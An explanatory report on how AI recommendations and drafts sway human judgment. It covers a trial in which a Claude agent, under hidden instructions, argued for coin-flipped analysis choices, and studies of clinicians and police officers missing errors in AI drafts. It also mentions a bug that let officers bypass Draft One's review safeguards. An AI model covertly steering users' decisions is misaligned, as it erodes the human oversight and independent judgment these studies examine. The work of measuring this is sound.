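Permission prompts and automated reviewers apply when an agent is about to act. By then, the assistant's recommendation has often already influenced the decision. Suppose the shop's assistant reads the complaint about the cracked kettle and begins, "I suggest refunding the whole order." To disagree, the support worker has to notice the problem and type an objection, while agreeing takes a word or nothing at all. The recommendation works as a default because it takes effect unless the user rejects it.

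Unlike a ticked box, a recommendation usually comes with reasons. Someone may follow it without thinking or because they thought about it and agreed.

### An agent with randomly assigned opinions

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial that Anthropic ran with 50 professional analysts. All had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish whether one thing causes another. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative.

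The cooperative subsidised an advice service for farms, and about 40% of its members had signed up. Its board wanted to know whether to extend or end the service, and had set a threshold of a 3–4% rise in productivity. The board had not said how to measure productivity, so the analysts had to make four decisions before answering. The options in the table come from Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), and the percentages come from a Chinese press report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

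| Decision | The two options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | All equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes before and after joining, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled, or the full membership | 81% |

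Both options were defensible each time. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for one of them, chosen by coin flip. It could not falsify data, and it could change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option. According to a German press account, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the analysts did not know about the instructions, and none guessed.

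Across the four decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, the coin would have matched their choice about 50% of the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues' main measure compares how often analysts chose an option, call it A, under each result of the coin flip:

effect = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

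Analysts followed the agent 86% of the time in both cases, so the difference is 86% − 14%, or 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). Unless some analysts deliberately did the opposite of what the agent advised, about 72 in every 100 decisions would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

Studies of ordinary defaults use the same kind of comparison, and the average difference in Jachimowicz and colleagues' yes-or-no studies was 27 points. The agent had several advantages over a typical default: it argued for its option, the alternatives were almost equally good, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. A support worker who knows the shop's refund policy may be harder to sway.

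Fifty people are enough to establish an effect this large, but not to measure it precisely. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection against choosing an analysis because it gives a striking result. This is a minor concern for the 72-point effect but a more serious one for the trial's borderline results. The trial also tested only one task, using synthetic data.

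Real agents have no hidden instructions to take a side, but they may still lean one way. Without an assigned opinion, the agent picked the same five options, including the final recommendation, in 91% of runs. Analysts at different organisations who use the same model could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

### The final recommendation

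A fifth coin flip determined whether the agent favoured extending the service or ending it. When the agent favoured extending it, 54% of analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. The registered estimate of the effect is 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's opinion made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time. The true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

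The lean may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. This effect was 23 points, but it is even less certain (p = 0.110).

The analysts may not have reached their conclusions independently, even though the effect at this stage was weak. Each earlier decision could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3–4%. Once analysts had an estimate, they mostly had to check which side of the threshold it fell on. In an unplanned analysis, the four earlier coin flips correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

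A manager who reviews only the final recommendation could easily miss this. Turner similarly points out that an analysis can have correct code and calculations and still depend on choices its author barely considered. An approval prompt at the end would come after the agent had exerted most of its influence.

### What happened when the analyst spoke first

The agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 38 cases, the analyst had already stated a preference. When the agent disagreed with it, 60% of analysts changed their preference, compared with 6% when the agent agreed. The registered estimate of this difference is 53 percentage points.

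One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for different choices on two decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

Analysts who spoke first ended up on the agent's side about 94% of the time when it agreed with them and 60% when it didn't. The average of the two is 77%, not far below the 86% for all decisions. This suggests that having a view first gave analysts limited protection against the agent's influence. The 60% is a rough figure because a coin flip decided whether the agent agreed, so it probably disagreed in only about 20 of the 38 cases.

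This is not a fair test of order, because the coin flip determined only what the agent recommended, and the analysts chose when to speak. Those who stated a preference early presumably had stronger views or more relevant knowledge, and might have resisted the agent even if it had spoken first.

### Persuaded, or just going along?

This trial measures the agent's influence rather than overreliance, because neither option was wrong. An analyst who hears a good argument for measuring yield per hectare, and has no strong reason to prefer the alternative, can sensibly accept it.

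Some of the evidence suggests that the agent persuaded the analysts. They later recalled most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify them without access to the conversation, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, which they could not have done if they had clicked through without reading.

Other evidence points to passive acceptance. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, so most analysts heard only one side. Some may also have gone along with the agent and then, when a questionnaire asked for their reasons, repeated its arguments because they had heard no others.

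The trial can't separate these explanations, and Herdagdelen and colleagues leave the question open. A follow-up could have some agents adopt an option without arguing for it. If analysts still followed it 86% of the time, the arguments would matter little. Another group of analysts could hear the best case for both options. Those who weigh arguments should then be much less likely to follow an option chosen by coin flip.

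Only 15% of analysts mentioned the agent in any of their explanations, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The first figure is weaker evidence that analysts overlooked the agent's influence than it may seem, because people who are asked why they chose a method normally give their reasons without saying where they heard them. Average confidence was similar for analysts who followed the agent on every decision (71 out of 100) and those who rejected its advice at least once (73), so confidence didn't indicate independence either.

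People can misjudge what influenced them even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The asking price swayed the agents as much as it did students, but the students admitted this, while the agents mostly denied it. In Anthropic's trial, research experience also made no reliable difference, nor did education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

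Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a challenge to the assumption that experts still make the important decisions when an agent does the work. The result is awkward for Anthropic, which sells such agents, so it is less likely than most vendor figures to be biased in the product's favor.

The same trial also gives a reason to use the agent. Reviewers who did not know which analyses had used AI found serious flaws in three of the 50 done with it (6%), compared with six of the 11 done without it (55%). The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. However, the 11 analysts had chosen to work without AI, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. With so few people, the true rate of serious flaws without AI could plausibly be from about 23% to 83%. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the agent prevented some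 serious mistakes. If so, taking it away to protect people's independence would lead to more of those mistakes, and changing when it gives its opinion might be a better option.

### Making people ask, wait or answer first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they can see or accept an AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic pauses serve the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people recruited online:

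- Answer on request: the AI's suggestion stays hidden until the person clicks a button.
- Delayed answer: the person sees a message that the AI is processing the image, and the suggestion appears after 30 seconds.
- Own answer first: the person decides alone, then sees the suggestion and can revise.

For each photo of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Two comparison groups saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also saw a note when the AI was uncertain. Another group had no AI.

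The results for picking the right ingredient to remove show the pattern best:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing cut overreliance by a quarter, from 64% to 48%. But people still did much worse on these questions than those who had no AI, and the extra step closed less than half of that gap. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

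Total accuracy hardly changed. If a is the share of questions on which the AI is right, r is people's accuracy on those questions and w is their accuracy on the rest, then:

total accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

With a at 75%, the figures in the table imply that r was about 72% when people saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% with cognitive forcing. These values are approximate because Buçinca and colleagues adjusted their averages statistically. The figures suggest that cognitive forcing made people reject more bad advice and more good advice. Good advice was three times as common, so a five-point loss on it nearly cancelled out a 19-point gain on bad advice.

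The extra steps also made the system less pleasant to use. On a five-point scale, people rated its complexity at 2.95 with cognitive forcing and 2.64 without. They trusted it slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, but neither difference was statistically significant. Across all the designs, people tended to handle the AI's errors best when using the ones they liked and trusted least. A company that picks its defaults by user satisfaction could therefore end up with the design in which users catch the fewest mistakes.

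Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient, raising success from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. Only the first group improved significantly on the whole task, which included choosing a replacement. That group also liked the extra steps less, while the second group's ratings did not change significantly.

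Later work casts doubt on whether showing the AI's answer only on request helps much. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer difficult questions or say "I don't know". The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether people requested the advice or saw it without asking. People with access were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident.

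Because the advice was always wrong, these figures don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. They do show that making people press a button to see advice offers little protection if they press it whenever a question is hard. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors worked better. People then asked for advice less, followed it less and declined to answer more often, though they still declined much less often than people who had no AI.

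### Radiologists who read the X-ray first

Experts working in their own field might behave differently from online participants planning meals. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists employed by Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start. The other eight recorded their own findings, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

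Final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings when the AI answered first and 89% when the radiologist did. This small difference is a misleading measure of how much the order matters, because most findings were absent. The AI flagged only 11% of them, so someone who marked nothing would also have agreed with it 89% of the time.

The flags provide a better test. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and added a red flag to those scoring 60% or above. Findings just below and just above 60% should look similar on an X-ray, so if radiologists marked the ones just above it much more often, that would suggest the flag influenced the radiologists' decisions.

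| | Marked present, AI score just below 60% | Marked present, AI score just above 60% | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 20% | 48% | 28 points |
| Radiologist first | 25% | 40% | 15 points |

The radiologists who read first rarely changed their answers after seeing a flag, so most of their 15-point jump presumably comes from real differences between the findings. The effect of showing flags first is probably closer to the remaining 13 points than to the full 28.

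Whether the AI answered first mattered mainly for less serious findings. When the AI flagged something that needed immediate care, radiologists' assessments agreed with it 67% of the time in the AI-first group and 65% in the other group. For the remaining findings, they agreed 76% and 65% of the time, respectively. Radiologists may have looked more carefully at anything life-threatening.

Participants who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate than the other group when the AI was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. On the findings where experts usually agree, the AI-first group scored 96% with a correct AI, compared with 94% for the other group. With an incorrect AI, the AI-first group scored 62%, compared with 66%. These differences are uncertain because the study had only 19 participants. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 91% for the AI-first group and 90% for the other,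 while the AI alone scored 94%.

Reading the images before seeing the AI's opinion didn't make radiologists weigh that opinion more carefully. The eight who did so changed only 70 of 10,560 assessments, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. Their own first answer had become the default, and taking the AI's advice now meant reopening work they had finished. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. They rated it lower for speed (2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2), although the two groups took about the same time.

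The radiologists knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers, and they had no case histories. Fogliato and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments with non-experts. Answering first improved accuracy only marginally in one and made no detectable difference in the other.

### A first answer doesn't always hold

People don't always defend their first answer as firmly as these radiologists did. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, gave 108 people 20 questions each on planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered every question alone before seeing the AI's suggestion. They abandoned 94 (46%) of the 203 correct first answers that were followed by a wrong suggestion, and fixed 200 (42%) of the 481 wrong first answers that were followed by a correct one.

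These participants were about as likely to abandon a right answer after bad advice as to correct a wrong one after good advice. Their accuracy rose from about 65% to 68%, well below the AI's 78%. Some later used a version that asked reflective questions or let them enter how confident they were. Neither feature significantly improved accuracy, but each was tested on only 18 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

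| Who had already answered | How the AI disagreed | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Veterinary radiologists | A flag and a confidence score | About 5% |
| People answering questions about diabetes meals | A suggested answer | About 43% |
| Data analysts in an unfamiliar field | Arguments in a conversation | 60% |

The studies differ in too many ways to say what explains this range. One plausible reason is knowledge of the subject, since the radiologists had a median of nine years' experience. Another is the AI's ability to argue, because an assistant that can reply to objections may persuade people to drop a first answer they would have kept if they had seen only a red flag. If so, older experiments with flags and scores could overstate how much answering first protects chatbot users.

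### Less agreement is not the same as better judgement

A design can reduce overreliance just by making people agree with the AI less often, even when it is right. Several recent experiments therefore also report whether people still followed good advice.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80%. Adding written reasoning to the AI's verdict made people follow more of its wrong answers and reject fewer of its right ones, but did not significantly change their overall accuracy. They also took longer, about 10 to 12 seconds per item instead of 6 or 7.

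The trained tutors were more independent, but this did not make them more accurate. When results with and without AI are combined, they gave the wrong answer on 66% of the items where the AI was wrong, compared with 74% for the other tutors. They also overrode the AI more often when it was right, and their overall accuracy was lower, at 71% versus 75%.

Even people who saw no AI verdict got slightly more than half of those items wrong. The AI's errors fell on questions that people also found hard, so many of the wrong answers that look like overreliance would have happened anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that when a person's first judgement already matches the advice, agreement cannot show whether they relied on it. Asking for an answer first therefore helps researchers identify these cases, even where it does little for users.

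The clearest null result is from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which compares several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Presentation changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. For each percentage-point increase in how often people followed correct advice, they rejected wrong advice 0.88 points less often. That figure would be 1 if people agreed more often regardless of the content. Overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one.

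These experiments mostly measure what people answer, so they give only indirect evidence about checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors. It classifies two as examining whether users doubted the answer and six as examining whether they checked it, while nearly all measured whether they relied on it. When people follow advice less often after a delay, they may have checked it more carefully, or the delay may just have annoyed them.

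Getting users to agree with the AI less often can still be worthwhile if accepting a bad answer does much more harm than rejecting a good one. If the AI is right 75% of the time and the 0.88 trade-off above holds, a design that lowers acceptance of correct advice by one percentage point loses 0.75 good decisions per 100 and prevents 0.22 bad ones. It is worthwhile only if a bad decision does at least 3.4 times as much harm as losing a good one. If the AI is right 97% of the time, that threshold rises to about 37 times. For the shop, delaying every refund suggestion might then be worthwhile for $2,000 orders but not for $60 kettles.

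## Do people correct drafts that the AI has already written?

An assistant can also deliver its answer as finished text, such as a reply to a customer or a page of medical notes. The user then has to find and rewrite any faulty sentences, and any they miss go out under their name. Researchers can easily measure editing by comparing the draft with what the person sent. Much of this research comes from hospitals, where AI drafts replies to patients' messages.

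### Doctors choose between a draft and a blank reply

Epic, a medical-records program, shows clinicians the patient's message and the AI's draft, with one button to start from the draft and another to start a blank reply. Neither option is preset, so this is close to an active choice. In Zendesk, the draft is already in the reply box.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 replies that 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital sent over 16 weeks in 2024. The software did not let clinicians send a draft straight to the patient. They started from the draft in 58% of replies, and in 43% of those (227 replies, or about a quarter of the total) they kept more than a tenth of its text.

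Clinicians were evidently willing to discard drafts, but the 43% figure depends heavily on how the researchers measured similarity. They used two scores, both based on matching words. Among replies classed as keeping less than a tenth of the draft, the typical overlap was 1% on one score and 58% on the other. On the second score, replies that clinicians started from blank had an overlap of only 16%. Many of the replies classed as discarding the draft therefore probably kept much of its wording.

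Earlier rates of draft use were lower. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in the summer of 2023, when the tool was new. On average, they started from the draft in 20% of replies where one was available. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of drafts between October 2023 and August 2024, and that the rate rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the AI's instructions. The Dutch clinicians had to complete an online course before they could use the tool, which may have selected for the more enthusiastic ones.

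*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few drafts and nearly always needed to edit those they did use. In one pilot from an earlier review, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. These pilots mostly tested GPT-4, and newer models may well write drafts that need fewer changes.

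Editing also took up much of the time that the drafts might have saved. Dutch clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft wrote faster but took longer to begin than those who started with a blank reply. Their median time per message was 153 seconds, compared with 157 for those who started blank. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result at UC San Diego, where access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and did not significantly change reply time.

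Longer reading times are mild evidence that doctors looked at the drafts. But the median rose only from 26 to 31 seconds for the first group to get the tool, and five seconds is too short to read a 100-word draft carefully. The true reading time could be longer, because not every message had a draft and doctors may have read some drafts after clicking the button.

### Most doctors missed the planted errors

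None of these studies shows how many errors got through. Biro and colleagues tested this in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-written replies, four of which contained a serious error:

- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
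- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

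At least 65% of doctors missed an error and at most 45% sent the draft unchanged, so at least 20%, or four of the 20, edited the draft and left the error in it. Only five doctors flagged the ketoacidosis reply, so at least six must have changed something else in it. A researcher who only counted edits would class all of these drafts as corrected.

The simulation was small, and no real patient depended on the answers. All the doctors worked from drafts, so we don't know how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. Still, the result suggests that editing a draft doesn't necessarily mean a doctor has checked it.

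### How doctors can edit often and still miss errors

In ordinary use, clinicians can do some checking before they edit, when they choose between the two buttons. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used an automated checker to look for errors in drafts at Stanford. Drafts that clinicians chose to use averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for the rest. Part of this gap may arise because the AI makes fewer mistakes on easier questions and clinicians are also happier to use drafts for them. The checker was also unreliable, matching a physician's error labels on only half of the 100 messages used to test it. But the gap suggests that clinicians reject some bad drafts outright, whereas Biro and colleagues asked doctors to work with the drafts they were given.

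Many edits also have nothing to do with errors. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye doctors in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The doctors answered each question in three ways: from scratch, by editing a draft directly, and by telling the AI what to change. In the two conditions with drafts, the researchers counted these changes:

| Type of change | Number |
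|---|---|
| Deleting unnecessary detail | 63 |
| Adding missing or local information | 43 |
| Correcting something wrong or ambiguous | 27 |
| Rewording or restructuring | 9 |

Only about one in five changes corrected an error, but some of those corrections mattered a great deal. One draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery, and a doctor changed it to say that one does. Another told patients to fast for six hours, but the doctor who flagged it considered two enough.

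Doctors also left advice they disagreed with. One draft said patients could wash their hair after a week. The doctor would have said two weeks but left the sentence unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". The doctor had noticed the difference, so more attention would not have changed the outcome. The draft had raised the threshold for making a change from preferring different advice to thinking the advice was wrong.

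Doctors changed only 34 of 144 drafts (24%) when the draft was already in an editable box, a much lower rate than in the hospital pilots. The pre-filled text may have made them more likely to leave the AI's answer alone, or the drafts may have needed fewer changes because the questions were general and required no knowledge of a particular patient. A hospital could test these explanations by giving half of its clinicians a pre-filled reply box and the other half the two buttons.

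The doctors had probably read many of the drafts they left alone, and leaving a good draft unchanged can be the right decision. Going by the published averages, they spent about 21 seconds on each one, enough to read roughly 60 words, though they may have accepted some much faster. Other doctors, who did not know how each answer had been written, rated the edited drafts more accurate and complete than answers written from scratch. They rated seven answers harmful in the direct-editing condition and 14 in the from-scratch condition.

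How well people correct a draft also depends on the kind of error. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, so people can be very good at correcting a machine's text. Speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, and the clinician may remember what was said. Omissions are harder to find because the reader has to notice what is missing. A fluent reply about stomach viruses contains nothing odd, so the doctor has to work out independently that the child might have ketoacidosis.

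### Police reports written from body-camera audio

Police officers face a similar task with Draft One, a product from the company Axon that turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. The officer is supposed to correct the draft and add what the audio doesn't capture, such as what people did without speaking. Draft One has several features meant to make officers read the text:

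| Feature | What the officer must do | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders for missing details | Fill them in or remove them | Always present |
| Sign-off | Confirm having reviewed and edited the draft | Required |
| Absurd planted sentences | Find and delete them | The agency decides whether to use them |
| No felonies or arrests | Nothing | On by default, but the agency can change it |

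The ACLU (2024), an American civil-liberties organisation, says one of the planted sentences might mention a flying squirrel entering the scene. It quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that feedback on this option was "not-great". Police Magazine lists the sign-off and placeholders among Axon's safeguards. In a separate article, the magazine quotes the company as wanting "enough friction points" for officers to take each step seriously.

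Filling in or deleting a placeholder is weak evidence of checking. An officer who fills one in has reached that point in the report but may not have read the paragraphs around it, and deleting one takes even less attention. A planted sentence is a better test, because an officer who leaves in the sentence about the squirrel hasn't read that part. But it catches only people who barely read the draft. An officer could remove the squirrel and still miss that the draft presents a "yeah" that meant "I'm listening" as an admission.

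In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation based on public records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One did not save the first draft or any later version. The officer copied the text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer had changed. Axon had also told a police department in Colorado about a bug that, on at least three occasions, let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

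Another agency setting, a line in the report disclosing the use of Draft One, determined whether anyone could find the AI-written reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required this line and found more than 3,000 reports with a keyword search. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list of theirs.

EFF concludes that Axon designed the product to avoid scrutiny. EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, but some of its evidence for this comes from Axon. A senior product manager at the company said it did not store the original draft because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Axon also advertises a log of each use "without storing the draft itself".

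An Axon spokesperson replied in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* that an officer must edit, review and approve every report, and that the product follows normal police practice, in which agencies save only the final version. EFF had already answered the comparison with normal practice by pointing out that an ordinary draft has one author while a Draft One report has two. Requiring officers to edit every report doesn't show that they find the errors, and without the first draft nobody could see how much they had changed.

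California has since made agencies keep it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill known as SB 524, which EFF had supported. California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which contains the resulting law, applies to any official police report written fully or partly with AI:

- The report must name each AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it.
- The officer must sign to verify having reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
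- The agency must keep the first AI-written draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- The agency must keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

Axon appears to have adapted the product. The contents page of its *Draft One User Guide* now lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report", so at least some agencies can presumably keep first drafts. The law does not require agencies to compare these drafts with the final reports.

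In Tai-Seale and colleagues' study at UC San Diego, the AI's drafts included by default a sentence telling patients that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message. A doctor who sent a draft without reading it would therefore be giving the patient a false assurance.

### Drafts can change what people want to say

People correct a draft only where it differs from what they want to say, and the draft itself may change what they want to say. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. As they wrote, some received text suggestions from a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side.

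Independent judges found that the posts leaned towards the assistant's side. The writers' own opinions leaned the same way in a survey after the task. The experiment covered only one topic, and it measured opinions soon after the task, so it doesn't show that the change lasted. But if a suggestion changes the writer's mind, the writer no longer sees anything to correct. This may also have happened to the data analysts in Anthropic's trial when they adopted their agent's arguments.

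In a more recent experiment, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about a short story, with an AI suggestion beside the text box for some tasks. They compared each response with the suggestion, including responses from people who had never seen it, because people writing about the same story will use some of the same words anyway. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote text closer to it in wording and sentiment.

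Welzel and Vincent gave complete answers only for the analytical task and outlines only for the creative one, so their experiment can't show whether an outline influences people less than a complete answer does. All the suggestions were also accurate, so similarity between people's responses and the suggestions isn't enough to show overreliance.

Hospital studies show that AI drafts can still influence replies after people edit them. At UC San Diego, access to drafts made replies 17.9% longer. This evidence is fairly strong because the researchers randomly decided which volunteers got the tool first. Dutch clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft sent replies with a median length of 54 words, compared with 34 when they wrote from scratch. The difference was much larger in Sharma and colleagues' study, where answers averaged about 90 characters when written from scratch and 335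 in the direct-editing condition. One doctor in that study worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

Doctors who send longer, politer replies may still be checking the AI's drafts, keeping the style but correcting the medical advice. In one example from UC San Diego, the AI's draft suggested that a patient with elbow pain might need an X-ray or physical therapy. The doctor kept the friendly opening, then explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much and asked the patient to come in for an examination. In another, the doctor kept the pleasantries but questioned a drug dose that the draft had offered to prescribe.

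### What an edit count measures

An edit count measures how much the final text differs from the draft, and some versions capture only part of that difference. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues calculated their percentage of "words adjusted" from the difference in length between the two texts, so a clinician who only replaced one dose with another would score zero.

Even counts that compare the words give little weight to many of the most important corrections. Suppose the assistant in the kettle example drafts a reply that apologizes and promises a refund of $180. Correcting the refund to $60 changes one number, while rewriting the apology could change 40 words. A support worker who rewrites the apology but leaves the amount alone has edited the draft heavily, yet the shop still refunds $120 too much.

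Style edits are poor evidence of checking because people can make them using only the draft. A doctor can shorten a sentence or soften its tone without opening the patient's record. To check a dose, the doctor has to compare it with the record or with what they know about the drug. If the dose is right, the text stays the same whether or not the doctor checked it.

Edits to facts are better evidence of checking. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edited passages in 200 notes that AI had drafted from recordings of medical appointments. Of these passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 27.3% involved medication, and only 7.2% involved language style. One clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg, a correction that required reading the line and knowing the dose.

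These figures show that clinicians change much more than the wording. However, the researchers sampled only notes that someone had edited, and they did not check whether the drafts or the final versions were correct. Some changes added detail for a specialist rather than fixing a mistake. The study therefore can't show what share of errors the clinicians caught.

Fewer edits are also hard to interpret. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compares summaries of hospital stays that trainee doctors edited from AI or physician drafts. The trainees made over 20% fewer edits to the AI drafts. Senior doctors judged the edited versions equal in overall quality, but found slightly more invented or muddled content in those that began as AI drafts. The AI drafts needed less work, but the trainees also seem to have left more of these errors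 in.

Hospitals have good reason to want fewer edits. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that errors and extra details in drafts can give doctors more editing to do. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) also treats heavy editing as a burden, but warns of the harm when clinicians send poor drafts unedited. If edits fall after a hospital installs a new model, the drafts may have improved or the doctors may have started to trust them too much.

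Asking people how much they check avoids some of these problems, if they answer accurately. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, including 56 who used AI for clinical documents at least weekly. These users said they checked an average of 70% of the AI's documents line by line, and 64% reported finding at least one error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the AI more tended to check less (correlation −0.31). Like other self-reports of checking, the 70% is probably too high.

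Researchers can plant errors in drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, or compare the final text with an independent record of what happened. California's police now have to keep the AI's drafts, which will let auditors count officers' edits, but someone will have to watch the footage to find the errors that officers missed.

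## Which designs get people to check more?

People can't check more than they have time to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. That doesn't include time to compare figures with their sources or fix anything. By August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked.

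According to *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), the estimate is based on the average amount of text per session rather than on measured reading times, and much of that text presumably doesn't need to be read. Anthropic also uses its own agents unusually heavily. But developers elsewhere describe a similar problem. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write, and half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

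*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Anthropic's Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. This figure could support asking people less often, but Hochstein points out that the company's paper never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may do much less harm than an unchecked mistake.

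Most designs for better checking are meant to focus the same amount of user attention on fewer or better-chosen things. Controlled experiments support some of these designs, while the case for others rests mostly on argument.

| Design | What the user does | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only for risky actions | Answers a few prompts | Controlled experiment: no more mistakes caught |
| Check-ins during a task | Confirms the work so far | Controlled experiment: less time spent |
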